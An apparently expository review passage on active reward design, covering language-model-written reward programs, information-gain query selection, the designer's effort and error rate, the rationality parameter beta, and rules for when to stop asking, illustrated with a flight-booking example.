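Hazra and colleagues used the best driving program to train a new policy in each of two new simulated environments, both of which a human driver completed. In the first, which had a different landscape but similar traffic, the car lasted an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps, compared with 759 using the reward from *Eureka* and 710 using the expert's. In the second, where several cars manoeuvred around it, the car lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 99 using *Eureka*'s reward and 71 using the expert's.

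The program therefore transferred better than its rivals, but was still far from adequate in heavy traffic. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, in which case a better reward wouldn't have helped. The experiment can't distinguish this from a flaw in the reward. Either way, the new policy optimised the chosen program unchanged. The system didn't represent the possibility that people had picked the program for reasons that didn't apply in heavy traffic, so it had no basis for driving more cautiously or asking for another judgement.

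### Towards a belief over programs

No published method seems to keep a belief over reward programs written by a language model and use information gain to choose which ones a person should compare. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings uncertainty into writing reward code, but its stated aim is to reduce redundant iterations and the resources used for evaluation. Merker and colleagues use information gain, but only over the weights of listed features.

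Among systems that write reward code, Ma and colleagues' racing system is fairly close to active inverse reward design because it uses old answers to decide which new programs to train. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten programs, and the system keeps the five that agree best with its stored comparisons. It measures agreement with the score that Muslimani and colleagues gave to practitioners, scaled from −1 for a program that contradicts every comparison to 1 for one that matches them all. This takes little computation because a program can score a stored trajectory without any training. After training, a vision-language model compares all ten pairs of the five resulting drivers, and one of the researchers comments on the winner.

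All ten repeats of the search produced a driver that met the limits on collisions and leaving the track, and three of these beat *GT Sophy*, a champion-level racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over time. When a language model rather than a person wrote the comments, only three of the ten met the limits. The vision-language model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement between humans.

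The filter probably contributed little to these results. In a separate test, it needed about 100 comparisons to predict the better driver comfortably more often than chance, but the search had stored at most 30 by its last round. The filter also keeps the programs most likely to win, whereas information gain favors programs that plausible true rewards would rank differently.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use the missing belief, a probability distribution over candidate programs, but for ordinary programs instead of rewards. A user wants a program that, for example, reformats names in a spreadsheet, and can give the correct output for any input. The language model supplies the prior probabilities of possible programs. The machine picks the input with the highest expected information gain, asks the user for the correct output and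 eliminates every program that gives a different one. It treats programs as the same if they agree on a fixed sample of inputs, and stops when one group of matching programs has more than half the probability.

If the right group starts with probability $p$ of at most one half, and every answer provides at least $\gamma$ bits, the number of questions is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma} \log_2 \frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

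If a group has a prior probability of one in a thousand and each answer gives at least one bit, that is nine questions. The machine can still return the wrong program if a group with a higher prior fits all the answers. On the *CodeARC* benchmark, the method improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model alone and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. Chan and Cotterell found that poorly calibrated prior probabilities limited the method's accuracy.

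Applying this to rewards would require a different kind of answer. A spreadsheet user knows the correct output, but a designer can only compare trajectories, not say what number her true reward gives each one. Because she makes mistakes, the machine would have to update with the discrete-query formula instead of eliminating programs. It could train a handful of policies, record what they do, and score the recordings with thousands of other programs as candidate true rewards, without training a policy on each. It could then show her the most informative pair of recordings.

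People and language models often add terms to a reward program to make training easier, such as a small bonus for facing the goal. With these terms, the program may produce excellent behaviour but rank other trajectories badly, and a Bayesian update would lower the program's probability because of those rankings. Programs also use different scales, so the same $\beta$ would imply a very reliable designer under one program and an almost random one under another.

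Ma and colleagues' results suggest a simpler combination. When they adjusted the weights in their generated programs to match the best one, the correlation rose to nearly 1, so the programs differed mostly in how much each term counted. A language model could write the terms once, and the machine could then query the designer about their weights using Mindermann and colleagues' existing methods. This would work only if the terms included everything the designer cares about, so she would still need a way to add a term when a video showed her something the model had left out.

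## What answering costs the designer, and how wrong answers matter

Watching recordings and supplying missing terms take up the designer's time, and she will sometimes answer wrongly. The experiments of Mindermann and colleagues can't show how much either matters, because a program answered every question. The machine was given the program's $\beta$, and longer lists didn't make the program less reliable. Mindermann and colleagues left tests with real designers to future work. The closest human evidence comes from studies in which people tuned reward weights, chose between two reward functions or compared trajectories.

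### The work in each type of question

In a discrete query, the designer watches one behaviour per option and picks the best. In a feature query, she moves a slider and watches the behaviour change, so she may watch up to nine behaviours for a weight with nine possible values. An environment query takes the most work because she must tune a whole reward function. Over four rounds of joint design, she must watch at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 behaviours, compared with 4 if she designs for each environment separately.

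If watching is the main cost, long lists look worse than they do when researchers count only questions:

| Options in a discrete query | Most bits per answer | Most bits per behaviour watched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 5.64 | 0.11 |

These are upper limits for a designer who never makes a mistake. But a designer answering twenty questions with 50 options each would have to watch 1,000 behaviours, and would probably choose less carefully towards the end.

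The effort of answering depends only partly on the number of behaviours. Feature queries assume that a choice is easier when fewer things change at once. Users also reported a lower workload with CRED than with random comparisons, although both methods used six questions per task.

### A slip, and a wrong value of β

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how reliable the machine assumes the designer is. Suppose her overnight penalty is 3 dollars, but she mistakenly picks the 6-dollar flight in the 6-or-8 question. If the machine assumes a $\beta$ of 1, its belief in the penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.23, as before. If it assumes a $\beta$ of 5, it calculates that a designer with this penalty would pick that flight only 0.7% of the time, while one with no penalty would pick it almost every time, so its belief falls below 0.01.

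| Assumed β | Belief after she picks 8 | Belief after she picks 6 | Bits expected from asking again after she picks 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.06 |

If the designer's actual $\beta$ is 1, she makes this slip about once in four times, so the machine that assumes 5 will often become almost certain of the wrong reward. If it asked again and she answered correctly, its belief in the right reward would return to 0.99, because at $\beta = 5$ a one-dollar mistake is far more likely than a two-dollar one. The machine that assumes 1 would only get back to 0.65. But the machine that assumes 5 calculates that asking again would yield only 0.06 bits of information on average, so it will probably ask about something else or stop.

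Repeating the question doesn't always correct a wrong assumption about $\beta$, either. If the penalty could be any number, her answers to the 6-or-8 question determine only the product of $\beta$ and the amount by which her penalty exceeds 2 dollars. A designer with a penalty of 3 and a $\beta$ of 1 picks the 8-dollar flight 73% of the time. A machine that assumes a $\beta$ of 5 would infer a penalty of 2.20 from that percentage, however often it asks. If her $\beta$ is 5 and the machine assumes 1, it would settle on a penalty of 7 and pay up to 7 dollars to spare her an inconvenience that she would pay at most 3 dollars to avoid.

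Varying the price gap removes most of this error. When the gap equals her penalty, she picks each flight half the time whatever her $\beta$ is, and how sharply her choices change around that point shows how reliable she is. This requires more than one list of flights, which is another reason to vary the environment. Bıyık and colleagues suggest learning $\beta$ along with the reward.

Mindermann and colleagues warn that $\beta$ may need tuning for each application, since a value that is too low wastes questions and one that is too high leads to overfitting. One value per person may not be enough, since in Basu and colleagues' pilot study the estimate of $\beta$ for comparisons more than tripled when the machine also asked about features. But a wrong $\beta$ doesn't always prevent good results. He and Dragan's method outperformed the alternatives with an assumed value at least ten times too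 high.

#### Letting her say that the options are equal

A designer who can't tell two options apart has to guess if she must pick one. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" answer. Their model has a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person notices, and the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 becomes

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta + R_2 - R_1}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the true rewards. The remaining probability goes to "About Equal".

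With $\delta = 1$ and a penalty of 3, the designer would pick the 8-dollar flight 50% of the time, call the flights equal 38% of the time and answer wrongly 12% of the time, down from 27%. The question's expected information gain also rises, from 0.30 to 0.35 bits, because even "About Equal" is mild evidence for the penalty. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, the "About Equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The simulated users followed the formula, so the result doesn't show whether people would use the option as intended or choose it to avoid thinking.

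### Designing for one environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested whether people find it easier to write a separate reward for each environment than one reward for all of them. Participants set the feature weights with sliders and watched the resulting behaviour. The machine then used inverse reward design to combine the separate rewards. He and Dragan's remark that independent design is less of a burden is based on this study.

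In the first experiment, 30 people recruited online used both methods to design rewards for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across the two experiments, independent design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also gave it 84.6% higher ratings for ease.

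Ratner and colleagues also ran inverse reward design on the joint rewards, to check whether some of the lower regret came from the inference rather than from the separate designs. That helped, but independent design still had significantly lower regret in both experiments.

They then varied the grid worlds, with 20 people for each new set:

- Independent design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two or all five, the methods performed about the same.
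- With three, seven or nine environments, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant, although regret was still lower and people still found independent design easier.
- People finished faster in environments where many different rewards produced the desired path, but the rewards they wrote there led to higher regret elsewhere.

The last result means easy questions can be uninformative. On the three-flight list, many rewards select the 7-dollar flight, so the designer finds one quickly and the machine learns little from her answer. If the machine chose environments only to make answering easy for her, it would keep showing her lists like that one.

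The results also fit Liampas's view that a person can judge a reward more clearly in each environment separately than across a whole batch. But Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they had to reproduce. This made regret measurable, and it meant that participants didn't have to work out what they wanted or remember a feature they had overlooked. The time saved is therefore good evidence about tuning weights, but little evidence about cases where a designer forgets a feature, such as overnight flights.

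### Checking a reward against a ranking

Another way to help the designer is to give her a score for each reward function. Muslimani and colleagues compare how a reward ranks a set of trajectories with how an expert ranks them. If there are no ties, the score is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number that they put in opposite orders.

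The flight designer ranks the 7-dollar flight first, the 8-dollar flight second and the 6-dollar flight third. Her reward omits the overnight penalty, so it puts the 6-dollar flight second. The two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, for a score of 0.33. The score reflects a mistake she couldn't see by watching the assistant buy the right ticket, because the rankings include flights she would never buy. But somebody has to rank those flights to compute the score, and that takes the same judgement as answering the question about the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights.

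With the score, the practitioners in their study chose better between two reward functions, and their average workload on a scale from 1 to 7 fell from 3.19 to 1.96, or to 1.83 with a plot of the rankings. They took about twice as long without the score, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Six of them spent the most time when they had only the reward functions, yet still chose worse. Three others chose perfectly without any score.

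These times don't include ranking the 12 trajectories. No person ranked them in the study, because Muslimani and colleagues used the task's own performance measure in place of an expert's preferences. Ranking 12 items by comparing pairs can take 29 or more comparisons, which exceeds the 20 questions in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments.

Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than tuning one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers acted as the expert, choosing the better landing in each of 148 pairs of videos. The participants saw 15 of these pairs, drawn at random. All of them could see the total reward their current weights gave each video. Six also saw the alignment score, updated after every change.

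Landers trained on the final weights of those six participants landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. In the group of five, the mean success rate and its standard error were both 0.20, which implies that one person's landers succeeded nearly every time and the others' almost never did. The score also reduced reported workload by about 30%, though participants who had it still changed the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it.

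That effort led Muslimani and colleagues to train a reward directly from comparisons, using a smooth version of the score as the objective. Each answer contributes $\tanh(\alpha d)$, where $d$ is the learned reward of the chosen trajectory minus that of the rejected one and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the function rises. This value always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of a wrong answer. Under the usual choice formula with $\beta = 1$, mistakenly choosing an option that is 3 points worse divides the probability of the true reward by about 21, and choosing one that is 10 points worse divides it by about 22,000. With the bounded objective and $\alpha = 1$, the two mistakes count almost the same.

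As $\alpha$ grows without limit, wrong answers provably don't change which reward scores best on average, provided that people answer each pair correctly more than half the time and some available reward agrees with all the correct answers. This result concerns the average over all possible data, so it gives little assurance when one of only six answers is wrong.

### Telling the designer what to look at

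Merker and colleagues try to make each answer more accurate by directing the person's attention. Their robot first uses demonstrations to identify which features the teacher neglected, since these vary more from one demonstration to the next than features the teacher attended to. Irrelevant features would also vary widely, so the robot takes ten votes from a language model on whether each feature matters to the task. If most votes are no, the robot shrinks that feature's weight towards zero, and does so more strongly the more votes agree.

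After editing its belief about the neglected features, the machine asks the person to focus on them. In the model of her answer, each feature $l$ has its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\xi_A) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \phi_l(\xi_A)\Big).$$

When an explanation is given, $\beta_l$ is zero for every feature it doesn't name, so the machine treats the designer's answer as a judgement about the named features alone.

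The simulated tests covered 20 combinations of task and neglected features, and a program gave both the demonstrations and the answers. After five questions, the edited belief had an average advantage of 13.0% over standard active learning. The advantage reached 30.8% after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction a sharp utensil pointed. It came mostly from discarding misleading evidence, and correcting only the irrelevant features helped less.

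In the user study, each of the 12 participants tried four versions, which had the edited belief, explanations, both, or neither. The edited belief alone improved the learned reward about as much as explanations alone, and the combination did best.

| Version | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Edited belief | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
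| Edited belief with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations lowered the workload significantly and made the purpose of the questions clearer. The edited belief had no effect on workload. Participants tended to rank the versions with explanations higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The study's task was easier than real reward design in several ways. Participants knew the four objectives and had seen three ideal movements, so they weren't working out their own preferences. A program, not the participants, supplied the flawed demonstrations. The researchers also gave the machine the correct diagnosis, so the study doesn't show what happens when the machine points people to the wrong feature.

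Directing attention also has a drawback when the diagnosis is right. Suppose the machine asks the flight designer to focus on overnight travel while she compares the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights. If she follows the instruction and ignores the price, she picks the daytime flight whether she would pay 1 dollar or 5 to avoid flying overnight. Her answer shows that she dislikes overnight flights but not how much, and the machine can't buy the right ticket without that amount.

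The same problem is why explanations eventually made results worse in the longer simulated runs. The machine caps the overall size of its weights, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the others shrank, and no answer corrected the balance. Merker and colleagues propose widening the instruction as the machine learns, but have not tested this with people. In the flight example, the machine could first ask about overnight travel alone, then drop the instruction for questions that weigh overnight travel against price.

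They also compared their participants' workload scores with those of 12 other people who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for moving the arm, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the scores were even closer without physical demand. Comparisons were less physically demanding but did not clearly reduce mental effort.

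### Choosing the type of question by its cost

If some questions take more work than others, the machine can weigh that work against what it expects to learn. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, let a robot choose between asking for a demonstration, a correction to a trajectory, a choice between two trajectories, or a yes-or-no verdict on one. The robot finds the most informative question of each type, then picks the type with the highest value of

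$$\frac{\text{information gain}}{\log(\text{cost})}.$$

They assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a choice and 5 to a yes-or-no question.

Taking the logarithm of the cost greatly reduces the effect of cost differences. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no question, but the robot will ask for one if it expects 1.86 times as much information. The result also depends on the units used for cost. If every cost were ten times higher, a demonstration would need only 1.35 times as much information. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid both effects.

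In Fitzgerald and colleagues' four simulated tasks, a program that knew the true reward answered all the questions. When the robot ignored costs, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to asking for choices between trajectories. When it considered costs, it asked more yes-or-no questions. On average, a robot that chose among question types learned more accurate rewards than one that used any single type, and had lower error for the same total cost. The advantage was clearest when the robot always asked from the same starting state, where a second demonstration would repeat the first.

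The costs were chosen as examples rather than measured. Cakmak and Thomaz's participants took about seven times as long to give a demonstration as to judge a movement, so the ratio of four may be too low. The robot also used the same $\beta$ for every type of question. To apply the method to reward design, an engineer would have to time designers at each task (choosing among options, setting sliders and writing rewards for new environments) and estimate how reliable they are at it.

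*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) widens the choice further with a robot that can ask for a preference, ask for a demonstration of a skill, do the task itself or leave it to the person. One comparison method in the paper scores a preference question by its most informative possible answer instead of the average over answers. By that measure, the 6-or-8 question is worth 0.42 bits instead of 0.30, so a robot using this method would ask too readily.

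### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost of a question from its information gain. The machine asks the question with the largest difference and stops when even that difference is negative:

$$\max_Q \; \big[\, \mathrm{IG}(Q) - c(Q) \,\big] < 0.$$

The cost $c(Q)$ can represent the time an answer takes or how hard the question is to interpret. In simulations with 100 random users, questions had a lower cost when one feature differed much more than the others. The cost was first tuned on other simulated users so that the machine stopped asking once its estimate had settled. With this cost, the stopping rule ended the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

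They also prove that this rule is optimal, but the proof compares stopping only with asking a list of further questions fixed in advance. A machine that chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes do better by continuing. Suppose, as before, that the machine gives the overnight penalty a probability of 5%, and that each question costs 0.08 bits. The 6-or-8 question is worth only 0.07 bits, so the machine should stop under this rule. But if it asks anyway, and asks a second question only when the designer picks the 8-dollar flight, the expected total gain exceeds the expected cost by 0.01 bits, because the second question is worth 0.24 bits in that case.

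The loss in this example is small, but the rule is more dangerous when the machine assumes the wrong $\beta$. At a cost of 0.1 bits, a machine that assumed a $\beta$ of 1 would ask again after the designer's slip, while one that assumed 5 would stop asking and buy overnight tickets from then on.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a simpler rule for a robot that works beside a person. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a threshold representing the burden of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. This spaces out the questions, but the rule doesn't check whether any question would help. On the three-flight list, a machine that could ask only about the 6-dollar and 7-dollar flights would keep interrupting the designer because it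 was uncertain about the overnight penalty, even though her answers could never reveal it.

Bits are also hard to compare with the designer's time, because nobody knows how many minutes a bit of information about the weights is worth, so it is easier to value questions in money. For a single purchase from the list with nonstop flights at 8 and 10 dollars, the 6-or-8 question was worth 25 cents. If the designer takes ten seconds to answer and values her time at 36 dollars an hour, an answer costs 10 cents, so the machine should ask. After she picks the 8-dollar flight, another question is worth less than 2 cents, so the machine should stop. But if it will buy a hundred such tickets, the second question is worth about 1.50 dollars, and the machine should ask it.

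This rule can fail after a wrong answer if the machine looks only one question ahead. When its belief in the penalty is 0.23, no single answer could change which ticket it buys, so it judges the next question worthless. Yet two correct answers would raise the belief to 0.92, and the machine would buy the designer the daytime ticket. Under a safer rule, the machine would estimate the value of short series of questions across a sample of the environments it will face, and stop asking when no series is worth the designer's time. This takes more computation, but the machine can do much of it while the designer is busy.

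The designer may want to stop answering before the machine would stop asking, and to decide whether to stop, she needs to know what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) distinguishes questions that are informative for the robot from questions that reveal its current estimate to the person. An informative question can mislead her. For instance, someone who sees only the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights may conclude that the assistant no longer accounts for her preference for nonstop flights. The proposed robot gives weight to both aims when it chooses questions, and the researchers prove that its questions become more revealing over time if the person's preferences stay fixed and her answers are consistent with them.
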